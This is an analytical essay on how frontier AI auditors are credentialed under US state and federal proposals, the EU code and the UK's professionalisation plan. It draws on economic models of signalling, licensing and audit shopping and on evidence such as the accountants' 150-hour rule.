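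The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each developer must have an annual audit of whether it has complied with the law's rules on publishing and following a safety framework. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

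An audit firm could satisfy the example in the law by having hired such experts in the past, even if none of them works on the audit. The law does not specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate competence, or how. The state keeps no list of approved auditors and does not examine them, so in practice the developer decides who is competent to audit it, until the state or a court disagrees.

Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring disclosure after the audit. The audit report must list the people involved, describe the methods and the information the auditor reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If that copy includes the names, an outside expert could check whether the auditors had the right background. This may be more informative than a certificate, although few members of the public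 could make that judgement.

The audit mainly checks process. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law. An auditor without technical expertise could therefore correctly report full compliance even if the developer's tests were too weak to reveal a dangerous ability.

### Proposals to license verification organisations

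As introduced in 2026, Virginia's bill HB 797 would have let AI verification organisations apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to a summary by VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. The version that became law, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead required a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether a framework for such organisations is feasible.

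The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provided only $25,000 for the commission's study. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, and to study licensing only if it recommended a framework. This order is sensible because a state that cannot measure risk will struggle to test whether an auditor measures it well.

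The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal licence for verification organisations. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and the House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire a licensed organisation to report at least every six months on how they manage catastrophic risk.

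Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant would submit a plan describing its proposed methods, the technical qualifications of its assessors and subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new technology. An official in the Department of Commerce would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and could consult expert panels. Unlike the Californian register, this process would assess competence before the first audit, but only from a plan and CVs. The bill does not require applicants to find faults in a test system, although the department might add such a requirement in its regulations.

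The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Of all these laws and proposals, this is the only one that explicitly makes a credential depend on whether its holder missed something important.

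This rule might take a long time to remove a bad assessor. If an assessor misses a serious weakness that has a 2% chance of coming to light each year, the chance that anyone discovers the mistake within five years is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). The rule also gives assessors a reason to report every conceivable weakness, because anything they mention may later protect their licence.

The required findings include independence from the AI industry, which could conflict with the need for expertise. Many people who know how frontier models fail have worked for the companies that build them. If the regulations exclude anyone with recent ties to a developer, assessors will be more independent but may be less able to find faults. A waiting period of a year or two would be a reasonable compromise.

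The bill would also require developers, including those too small to need a licensed assessor, to have a separate annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers would choose this auditor, who would not need a licence, unlike the assessors who judge whether the frameworks are good enough. The wording on the auditor's competence is almost the same as in Illinois.

### The European code and the White House accord

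The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks, with some exceptions. To qualify, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk being tested, such as biological weapons, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security.

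The code comes closer than the American laws to describing the skills a technical evaluator needs. A general certificate in AI governance would not be enough to meet its description. However, the developer makes the initial decision about who qualifies, and may go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and cannot find a suitable one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason to set requirements so high that nobody meets them.

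The White House accord of September 2026 set the earliest deadline. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. As Desai complained, the accord sets no qualifications for those auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

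| Law or plan | Must a developer have an audit? | What must the auditor show? | Who judges this before the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | Registration details and a fee | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | No | Expertise, under criteria due by 2028 | State agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large | "Demonstrated competence" | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act bill, licensed assessment | Yes, if very large | An adequate plan, qualified staff and independence | Department of Commerce |
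| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | Yes, if large | "Demonstrated competence" | Developer |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | Developer |
| White House accord | Yes for six companies | No set qualification | Developer |

### Why the UK is starting with people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individuals, certify the methods they use, or accredit the firms that employ them. It chose to begin with individuals, an approach it calls professionalisation.

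The UK government chose its approach partly because the alternatives, certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, have drawbacks. Certifying methods can be slow and expensive. The government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost deters many firms. A certified method is also hard to change when better ones appear. Accrediting firms requires agreed standards, and few exist. Firms also do such different kinds of work that one general set of requirements would be difficult to write.

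Most of the benefits the government expects from professionalisation concern confidence. Firms could show clients that their staff had appropriate qualifications, and certified staff might attract more business. Both could happen even if the certificate measured skill poorly. The government recognises part of this problem and warns that a scheme needs careful design and good training to support it. It thinks setting up a regulated body immediately may be premature.

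Research for the roadmap found that firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and teach too little of practical use. A national certificate that only required an existing course would therefore do little to improve auditors' skills. The government's model for certification is the UK Cyber Security Council, which assesses people against standards for separate specialisms. AI auditing would probably be the first specialism to get a certificate, because the government considers it more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

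The national consortium that began this work in June 2026 has an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's members, who include the national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute where Groves works. By September 2026 the consortium was working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a guide to the information auditors need from developers, according to techUK's *One year on*.

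A professional register may be set up before any test of skill. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes a register as a likely way for people to show that they follow the code of ethics, and includes a registration process among the first year's results. Recommendations on future certification are also due that year, but a working certificate is not. Early registration might therefore show only that someone has promised to behave well, not that they can find a fault. This would still have some value, because honest reporting matters as much as skill, but the title given to registered people should not suggest that their skill has been tested.

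Several members of the consortium could gain from its recommendations. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and says its own recommendations appear throughout the government's roadmap. It might run or help run any resulting register. The national accreditation service could earn fees from accrediting certifiers. These bodies also have decades of experience running such schemes, so excluding them would be a mistake. Before anyone has to pay for a certificate, the consortium could reassure outsiders by publishing evidence that its skills framework predicts good audits.

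### The case for and against these rules

Supporters of California's approach argue that it gives a new market some basic order. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organisation, wrote to AB 1405's author that the two bills together form a "thoughtful and durable framework" for safety and accountability. Even without testing auditors, a register would show how many firms audit AI for compliance with California law, what certifications they hold and which standards they use. If the agency let researchers compare this information with the misconduct reports it receives, they could check whether certified auditors attract fewer complaints. Complaints are a poor measure of the faults auditors miss, but nobody can make even this comparison today.

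Some support for such rules comes from companies that would profit from them. BABL AI backed an early version of AB 1405, according to a post on its own website (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). A public register with a space for certifications would help the company sell both its audits and its certificates. Desai's firm would also benefit if the government required auditors to be accredited. Both companies may be right that untrained competitors are a problem, but they are less reliable judges of how strict the requirements should be, because each extra requirement they already meet protects them from competition.

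The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Its members may hire AI auditors, and stricter rules would raise the prices they pay. A company that sells the same software in every state also has reason to fear differing rules about who may audit it. By 2029, a firm that audits one large developer might need to register in California, have demonstrated competence for Illinois, and, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, hold a federal licence.

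The laws already contain some protection against duplicate requirements. SB 813 tells the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere where practicable, and Illinois would let developers comply through a designated federal law if its audit rules were at least as strict. Neither provision makes one state's auditor credential valid in another, although that would help small audit firms most. But states should be careful about recognising each other's credentials before any of them requires a test of skill, because an auditor could then register in the cheapest state and advertise that registration in all the others.

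## Economic theory of when a credential reveals skill

Auditors join California's register by filling in a form and paying a fee, and earn ISACA's AAIA certification by passing a multiple-choice exam. Economists have built simple models to explain when such requirements help buyers recognise skill and when they only raise costs. The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about whether training improves skill, how many skilled people are available and who sets the standard.

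### How a market can lose its good auditors

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality below p. The average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth only ¾p to a buyer, so buyers refuse at every price and no cars are sold.

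The same thing could happen to auditors. Suppose an audit is worth $100,000 to a client if the auditor is competent and $20,000 if not, and that 30% of auditors are competent. A client who cannot tell them apart will pay up to the average value:

0.3 × $100,000 + 0.7 × $20,000 = $44,000

If competent auditors can earn $60,000 for the same work inside an AI company, they will leave, and the price of an audit will fall to $20,000. Clients cannot fix this by offering everyone $60,000, because incompetent auditors would accept it too and the average audit would still be worth only $44,000.

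Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Guarantees and brand names work less well for audits than for cars, because a buyer soon notices that a car has broken down but may never learn that an auditor missed a fault. A credential could help before the client hires an auditor. Akerlof also warned that such institutions can concentrate power, which causes its own problems.

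Auditors' clients know more than the car buyers in Akerlof's model, since they can read CVs and call previous clients. The market is therefore unlikely to collapse completely, but the best auditors could still be underpaid enough to prefer other work.

### An easy exam and a sharper one

An exam can raise the price clients will pay by screening applicants, which means sorting them with a requirement that unskilled people tend to fail. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are competent. An easy exam passes 90% of the competent applicants and 50% of the rest, while a stricter exam passes 80% of the competent applicants and 10% of the rest.

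| | Easy exam | Sharper exam |
|---|---|---|
| Competent applicants who pass | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Other applicants who pass | 35 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Total who pass | 62 | 31 |
| Share of holders who are competent | 44% | 77% |
| Average value of a holder's audit | $54,800 | $81,900 |

Clients would pay up to $54,800 for an auditor who had passed the easy exam. That is more than $44,000, but competent auditors would still leave because they can earn $60,000 elsewhere. The sharper exam would keep them. A credential can therefore give clients some information about skill without raising pay enough to keep skilled auditors.

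The ratio between the two groups' pass rates determines how much a buyer learns:

odds that a holder is competent = odds before the exam × (pass rate of the competent ÷ pass rate of the rest)

Before the exam, the odds that a candidate is competent are 3 to 7. Passing the easy exam multiplies those odds by 1.8, and passing the sharper exam multiplies them by 8. A buyer could not learn this from the overall pass rate alone. An exam that failed 69% of competent candidates and 69% of incompetent ones would have the same pass rate as the sharper exam, but a buyer would learn nothing about a candidate's competence from a pass.

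Prerequisites like ISACA's can make an exam look better at identifying competent people than it is. By the same formula, if an entry requirement raised the competent share of applicants to 60%, then 73% of those who passed the easy exam would be competent, but most of the increase from 30% to 73% would be due to the requirement.

Retakes can undo much of the screening. Suppose each candidate may take the sharper exam four times, as ISACA allows within a year, and each attempt is independent. About 34% of incompetent candidates would eventually pass, along with nearly all competent ones, so only 55% of holders would be competent. In practice, someone who lacks a skill will often fail for the same reason each time, so retakes would probably reduce the share of competent holders by less than this.

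However, the sharper exam fails six competent people, compared with three for the easy exam. If the credential is voluntary, those six can keep working and try to persuade clients in other ways. If it is a licence, the public loses a fifth of its competent auditors.

An issuer that charges an annual fee would collect it from twice as many people under the easy exam. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who choose which test to take and whether to disclose the result. They found that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for certification. Their result fits the AI credentials on sale, which show that someone passed but not how well.

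### When a costly credential works as a signal

Able people may also choose to earn a costly mark to show that they are able, which economists call signalling. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that this can work even if earning the mark teaches nothing. A signal separates the skilled from the unskilled only if

cost to the skilled < reward for having the signal < cost to the unskilled

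In Spence's example, an unskilled worker is worth 1 to an employer and a skilled worker is worth 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. Those y* units cost a skilled worker y*/2 and an unskilled worker y*. The signal works if y*/2 < 1 < y*, which means y* is between 1 and 2. Skilled workers then get the education and unskilled workers don't, so employers' beliefs about education turn out to be correct.

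A course that costs everyone the same cannot pass this test, because the reward would have to be both above and below that cost. Suppose a one-week course with a certificate of attendance costs each auditor $5,000. Everyone will take it if the certificate raises their fees by more than that, and nobody will if it raises them by less.

Auditors might have to take such a course anyway. Suppose clients assume that anyone without the certificate is incompetent, so they offer non-holders $20,000 and holders the average of $44,000. A $5,000 course then raises each auditor's pay by $24,000. All of them take it, and clients learn nothing about any of them. Spence called requirements like this "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

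An exam, unlike an attendance certificate, can cost incompetent candidates more than competent ones. Suppose each attempt at the sharper exam costs $5,000 in fees and study time. If candidates learn nothing from failing, and competent ones need 1.25 attempts on average while incompetent ones need ten, their expected costs are $6,250 and $50,000. The exam deters incompetent candidates if passing is worth $30,000 to them, but not if it is worth $80,000. An exam could therefore stop deterring them once more clients value the credential, unless the issuer limits retakes or makes the exam harder.

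Spence also noted that a signal can be easier to acquire for people who are good at one job but not for people who are good at another. A privacy lawyer might need a week to prepare for a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, and a machine-learning engineer a month. The credential could then be a useful signal of skill at reviewing policies but a misleading signal of skill at testing models.

Signaling can also waste effort. In Spence's example, education requirements of y* = 1.1 and y* = 1.9 sort workers equally well, but the second requires far more education from skilled workers. If 70% of workers are unskilled, everyone earns 1.3 when nobody signals. With y* at 1.1, skilled workers earn 1.45 after subtracting the cost of their education, and unskilled workers earn 1. With y* at 1.9, skilled workers net only 1.05, so both groups are worse off than without signaling. Sorting may still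 benefit society overall if it puts the best auditors on the most dangerous systems.

Spence assumed that employers eventually learn how productive each worker is and revise their beliefs if the signal was misleading. Clients of AI auditors often don't find out that a credential was misleading, because many of the faults auditors miss are never discovered.

### Minimum standards

Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* examined whether a minimum standard could repair a market like Akerlof's. In the model, as set out on the blog Healthcare Economist, practitioners' quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and better practitioners could earn more elsewhere. Without a standard, everyone from 0 up to some quality q* does the work, so the average quality is q*/2. A minimum standard L raises the average to (L + q*)/2. Buyers then pay more, which attracts better practitioners and raises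 q*.

Suppose 100 people could each do one audit. Someone of quality q produces an audit worth $120,000 × q and could earn $100,000 × q² in another job. With no minimum standard, the 60 least skilled people do the work for $36,000 each, and their average quality is 0.30. A standard of 0.2 excludes the 20 least skilled and attracts about 16 people who are better than any of the original 60. The resulting 56 auditors have an average quality of 0.48 and earn about $57,500 each. The total value of the audits, minus what the auditors could have earned elsewhere, rises from $1.44 million to $1.78 million. A standard of 0.7 leaves only 30 auditors and reduces that total to $0.87 million, because it excludes many people whose audits were worth more than their other jobs would have paid.

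Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. A higher standard can reduce the number of auditors, which lets those who remain charge more. Suppose a stricter rule reduces the number of auditors from 50 to 40 and raises the fee from $60,000 to $80,000, with no change in quality. If each auditor does one audit, the remaining 40 gain $800,000 in total at their clients' expense, and ten clients go without an audit. A professional body that answers to its members would consider the auditors' gain but might ignore the clients' losses.

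Leland's warning applies less to a voluntary exam like the AIGP than to a future licence whose standards auditors help to write, because the AIGP's issuer gains when more people hold the credential.

In Leland's model, minimum standards help most when buyers are sensitive to quality, demand falls little as prices rise, and quality is cheap to provide. Where the law requires an AI audit, demand will fall little because developers will mostly pay the higher price. But quality is expensive because people who can find faults in advanced models are scarce. Leland also assumes that better suppliers have higher opportunity costs. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that licensing is not always desirable if better suppliers have lower opportunity costs instead. Leland's assumption seems more realistic for AI auditing, since the best model testers can probably also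 earn the most elsewhere.

A stronger objection comes from Berk and van Binsbergen's *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (2019). In Leland's model, higher prices bring in better practitioners. Berk and van Binsbergen assumed instead that the number of skilled people is fixed, so higher prices attract only charlatans, who know they cannot do the work. They found that removing charlatans then leaves consumers worse off.

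Suppose there are 30 skilled auditors, 30 charlatans whose audits are worthless, and 100 clients, whose valuations of a good audit are spread evenly from zero to $100,000. Before regulation, the 60 keenest clients each buy an audit that has a 50% chance of being good. The least keen of them values a good audit at $40,000, so the price is half that, $20,000. The state then removes every charlatan. The 30 keenest clients now hire the 30 skilled auditors, and the price rises to $70,000. Skilled auditors earn more than three times as much, while the clients' total gain, after paying for their audits, falls from $900,000 to $450,000.

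Berk and van Binsbergen found that buyers are worse off even if the government only tells them who the charlatans are, so voluntary certification can also hurt buyers. They thought it was premature to abolish regulation based on their model, and asked regulators to identify which of its assumptions fails.

The economic model includes only buyers' and sellers' gains, which is clearly wrong for AI audits because job applicants, users and governments also rely on audit reports. A worthless audit that declares a dangerous AI model safe can harm people who never paid for it, so removing the charlatan might be worthwhile even if clients lose. The assumption that the supply of skill is fixed is reasonable for the next year or two but poor for the next ten, because more people can learn to test AI models.

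### Compulsory training

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a requirement that practitioners invest in training. When clients cannot see how much care a practitioner takes, the practitioner is tempted to do poor work and charge for good work. Shapiro argued that training reduces this temptation. For example, an auditor who has already learned to test a model for hidden behaviour needs less extra time to do it properly, so skipping it saves less time.

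Clients who value quality highly gain from such a rule at the expense of those who do not. A bank that uses AI to approve loans might gladly pay an extra $10,000 for a better-trained auditor. A small employer that only needs impact ratios for a hiring tool might get no benefit from the training but would still have to pay for it.

The case for a licence also depends on whether clients can see how much training an auditor has. Shapiro found that licensing may raise the total benefit to buyers and sellers if clients cannot see this. When they can, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because clients who wanted a highly trained auditor could already choose one. AI auditing lies between these cases, since a client can check whether an auditor has a degree but not how much practice they have had at finding faults. Clients could learn more about training from certification,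 but Shapiro warned that practitioners may then train too much to impress them.

### Control by existing practitioners

Leland and Shapiro ask what a well-designed standard could achieve, whereas the University of Chicago economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler asked who would design it. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) observed that pressure to license an occupation "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself", and rarely from customers they have cheated. Barbers care a great deal about who else may cut hair, while customers spend too little on haircuts to lobby the state government about it.

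Practitioners also usually run the licensing boards. Friedman cited a survey by Walter Gellhorn, which found that 75% of American boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. Practitioners may be the only people able to judge skill, but they also profit from excluding competitors. Some requirements had no visible connection with competence, such as a 1952 Texas rule that made applicants for a pharmacist's licence swear that they were not communists. Friedman added that voluntary certification is often a step towards licensing, so rules that seem harmless in a voluntary AI certificate could matter more if it became a licence.

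Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, proposed that every occupation with enough political power will try to control entry. An occupation should prefer this to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. Stigler tested the idea by checking whether American states licensed occupations earlier where their members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities. The results tended to support this, but Stigler called them "not robust", and more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

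Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that even clear results would have had another explanation. States may have licensed large, urban occupations first because the public most needed protection there. A rule can also serve both practitioners and the public.

California's special provision for accountants fits both explanations, since it favours established practitioners and avoids duplicate rules. Stigler's theory also predicts resistance to strict licensing of AI auditors. Occupations that mainly serve businesses are licensed less often because business customers can organise against higher prices. The Business Software Alliance did oppose an early version of California's register.

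### What each account predicts

The table shows what should happen in each case. The first row describes a market without a useful credential, and the other rows describe the effect of introducing one.

| Account | Quality of audits | Auditors' pay | Price of an audit | Number of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akerlof: buyers cannot judge skill | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls, as skilled people leave |
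| Spence: signal costs the skilled less | Holders are better, but earning it improves nobody | Up for holders, down for others | Up for holders, down for others | Little change |
| Spence: signal costs everyone the same | No change | Down by the cost of the signal | Little change | Little change |
| Leland: modest minimum standard | Average rises | Up | Up | Down, but skilled people join |
| Berk and van Binsbergen: fixed supply of skill | Average rises | Up for the skilled | Up by more than quality justifies | Down |
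| Shapiro: compulsory training | Each auditor improves | Up, partly to repay training | Up | Down if some clients stop buying |
| Friedman and Stigler: control by incumbents | No reliable gain | Up for incumbents | Up | Down |

A useful standard and a cartel both tend to raise prices and reduce the number of workers, so we can't tell from these changes alone which account is right. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) allow for both in a model, estimated for American occupations, where licensing restricts the supply of workers but can also make consumers willing to pay more.

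Measures of quality are more informative. If auditors find more faults after a course than before it, and similar auditors who did not take the course show no improvement, that supports Shapiro's account. If credential holders were already better before the course, that is evidence for signalling. If holders and similar non-holders find the same number of faults while fees rise, incumbents probably benefit most.

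### When the client prefers a lenient auditor

All of these models assume that buyers want quality, but a company that pays for its own audit may not. Suppose a hiring tool has a serious fault that would cost the company $200,000 to fix if an auditor reported it. If the auditor misses it, there is a 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million, so the expected cost is $100,000. The company is then $100,000 better off, on average, with an auditor who misses the fault. If the chance of a lawsuit were 30%, the company would want an auditor who finds the fault. The harm to rejected applicants affects the choice only as far as it costs the company money.

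A legal requirement to hire a credentialed auditor does not remove this incentive. The company would look for the most lenient auditor with an accepted credential, and auditors would look for the cheapest credential that companies could accept. In Spence's terms, auditors would be rewarded for having the credential and no longer for the skill it is supposed to show.

Some financial audit clients do appear to shop for favourable opinions. A study described by the American Accounting Association estimated that 57% of the companies in its sample had done so. Of those companies, 16% received a warning that they might soon go out of business, compared with 28% of the others. Healthier companies also get fewer warnings, so the raw difference does not show how much shopping helped.

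Companies may also change auditors for good reasons. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or an Accurate One* reports research that linked switches more to getting better financial information than to hiding bad news. Clients tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found that experienced participants choosing an auditor gave the most weight to the accuracy of its past opinions. They gave almost as much weight to how well the auditor communicated with management, and the difference was not statistically significant.

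A client can even end up with a less critical auditor without looking for one. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models a current auditor who knows how difficult or risky the client is and a rival bidder who does not. In this model, the rival is therefore most likely to win the clients whose problems it has underestimated, and clients who switch pay less on average and receive favourable reports more often. An AI auditor with an excellent credential could make the same mistake when bidding to audit an unfamiliar AI model.

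A company might also hire a skilled auditor to find faults confidentially. After fixing the ones that are cheap to fix, it could hire a more lenient auditor to write the report that regulators see. Credential holders could be in demand for either job, so high fees would not show that their published reports are more accurate.

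## Natural experiments on occupational licensing

American states license different occupations and change their rules at different times, so economists can test theories of licensing by comparing states. Suppose the number of new accountants falls by 20% in a state that adopts a stricter rule and by 5% over the same years in states that do not. Economists would attribute the 15-point difference to the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups of states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the change, but not whether they would have continued to match without the new rule.

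Accountants are the closest comparison for AI auditors, but studies of other occupations help explain when a licence improves quality and who responds to it.

### Effects on workers and consumers

Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. On average, it reduced the total benefit workers and consumers got from an occupation by 12%, and workers bore 70% of that loss. Higher wages covered only 60% of workers' cost of getting the licence.

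For every $100 that licensing added to prices, consumers were willing to pay about $80 more for licensed workers, which left them about $20 worse off. If licences only restricted entry, as Friedman feared, consumers would not have been willing to pay anything extra.

Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of quality, however, because it depends on what consumers believe. Clients might pay more for licensed AI auditors even if those auditors found no more faults. The estimate also leaves out harm to third parties. The Minneapolis Fed, part of the US central bank, notes in its summary of the research that the estimate provides little information about occupations that every state licenses or that none does. The first group includes accountants, and the second still includes AI auditors.

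*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, also compares licensing with no licensing. Licensing reduced the probability that a worker entered an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, which implies a fall from about 9% to 7%. Fees and minimum requirements for age and education accounted for the effect. California's register of AI auditors will have a fee but no minimum age or education requirements, so its effect on entry will depend heavily on the size of the fee.

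### Midwives and teachers

Licensing midwives appears to have reduced deaths among American mothers by roughly 7%. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) made this estimate in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* by comparing states and cities that began licensing them at different times between 1900 and 1940.

This is stronger evidence than most licensing studies offer, because the researchers measured the harm the licence was meant to prevent. The main doubt is whether places that licensed midwives were also improving public health in other ways. Licensing probably helped because many midwives had little formal training, and because a few simple practices, such as better hygiene, could prevent infections. AI auditors have fewer practices known to prevent harm, so a licensing body would have less to teach or test.

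Results for teachers are mixed. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2008) compared American states that required new teachers to pass a test with states that did not. Testing was associated with higher pay, but teachers did not come from more selective universities. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) also measured quality by university selectivity, using data for 1991–2007. It found that stricter rules, especially on academic coursework, reduced the number of secondary school teachers from the least selective universities.

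Both results could be right, because a rule can remove the weakest candidates without changing the average much. If 5% of auditors each find 20% of faults and the rest each find 60%, replacing the weak ones with typical auditors raises the average only from 58% to 60%. But removing the weak ones could be important in AI auditing, where a company that wants a clean report may look for the weakest auditor available.

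The university a teacher attended is a crude measure of how well they teach, and neither result shows whether pupils learned more. A study that measured AI auditors' competence by their degrees would have the same weakness.

### How customers and employers use licences

Licences can guide buyers' choices only if buyers consider them. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied whether they do, using data from a large online platform for hiring home-improvement professionals. The platform displayed a professional's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could see whether customers became more likely to hire that person once the licence appeared. Customers responded much more to reviews and prices than to licences. In states with stricter licensing rules, prices were higher and fewer professionals competed for each job, but customers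 were no more satisfied.

Customer satisfaction is a reasonable measure of a painter's work, but a homeowner may be delighted with an electrician who left dangerous wiring behind a wall. AI audits are more like electrical work, because a client may not notice what the auditor missed. Companies buying audits also have fewer reviews to consult, because few AI auditors have long public records and much of their work is confidential. Companies might therefore give more weight to credentials than homeowners do.

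Licences seem to tell employers something about workers in some cases. In *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing*, Blair and Chung (2018) compared the wages of licensed and unlicensed American workers by race and sex. Racial and gender pay gaps were smaller among licensed workers. Black men gained most from licences that people with felony convictions could not obtain, which suggests that some employers had wrongly suspected them of having a criminal record.

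This kind of signal can be valuable even if it reveals nothing about skill. In AI auditing, an open exam might help a self-taught model tester whom clients would otherwise overlook, but ISACA's prerequisites would keep that person from taking its exam. Blair and Chung's comparison is also weakened by the fact that people choose whether to get a licence, so licensed workers may differ from others in ways that a wage survey does not record.

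### The 150-hour rule for accountants

Only a certified public accountant (CPA) may audit the financial statements of an American public company. Candidates must pass a national exam. Until the 1980s, they generally also needed 120 credit hours of university study, which usually take four years. Florida raised the minimum to 150 hours in 1983, in effect adding a fifth year. In 1988, 84% of voting members of the American Institute of CPAs, the national professional body, backed the same requirement for new members. Fourteen states and territories adopted it in 2000, and Colorado was the last to do so, in 2015.

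Supporters argued that accounting standards, tax law and audit methods had become more complex. They also expected the fifth year to attract better students, improve their communication skills and keep them in the profession longer. But most states did not require the extra courses to cover accounting, auditing or tax, so a candidate could satisfy the rule with a second major in an unrelated subject.

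Universities also had an interest in what the licensing laws required. According to Barrios (2021), *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Oklahoma's first bill would have required graduate courses. It failed after four-year universities, some of which could not offer such courses, lobbied against it. A later version without this requirement passed.

Existing CPAs did not have to go back to university, so the AICPA members who voted for the rule avoided its cost and stood to gain if fewer people competed with them. This fits Leland's warning that a profession tends to set its own standard too high, although governments often apply new requirements only to newcomers.

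### Fewer accountants, including good ones

Barrios studied exam results by university from 1984 to 2004. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, used state licence records for 511,647 CPAs from 1986 to 2019. Both studies compared states that had adopted the rule with states that had not yet done so.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule | Study |
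|---|---|---|
| People taking the exam for the first time | Down 15% | Barrios |
| Candidates who passed all four sections in one sitting | Down 10% | Barrios |
| Candidates who failed all four sections | Down 14% | Barrios |
| New Black and Hispanic CPAs | Down 26% | Sutherland and colleagues |
| New white and Asian CPAs | Down 14% | Sutherland and colleagues |
| Time to promotion | No significant change | Barrios |
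| Disciplinary action | No significant change | Sutherland and colleagues |

After the rule, the average number of candidates from each university who passed all four sections at a sitting fell from 3.75 to 2.87. The number who failed every section fell even faster, from 11 to 7, so the share who passed everything rose from 16% to 17%. The pass rate alone is therefore misleading. The profession lost people who would have passed easily, and discouraging those who would have failed did nothing for the quality of CPAs, because the exam already kept them out.

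Timing could explain some of the decline. The number of candidates rose by 21% in the year before a state's rule took effect, as people hurried to qualify under the old requirement. But Barrios found that the decline lasted at least three years, so it was not just a gap left by people who had taken the exam early.

Strong candidates may have left because an extra year at university can cost skilled people more than unskilled people, contrary to Spence's condition for a useful signal. Suppose tuition is $14,000, and a strong student could earn $70,000 in that year while a weak one could earn $50,000. The year costs the strong student $84,000 and the weak one $64,000. If both find the courses easy to pass, the requirement deters the strong student more.

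The requirement also screened people by wealth. Sutherland and colleagues found that entry fell significantly only in states that offered students less financial aid. After the rule, new CPAs tended to come from universities whose students had richer parents. The researchers estimated that without the rule, the country would have had 1,390 more Black and Hispanic CPAs over ten years, about two years' worth of new entrants from those groups at the time.

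They had to infer race from names, which causes some errors, but they found a similar decline in the minority share of accounting graduates using data in which students reported their own race. Results also differ between occupations. Blair and Chung found in another study that licensing reduced entry more among white workers than among Black workers in jobs such as teaching and administration.

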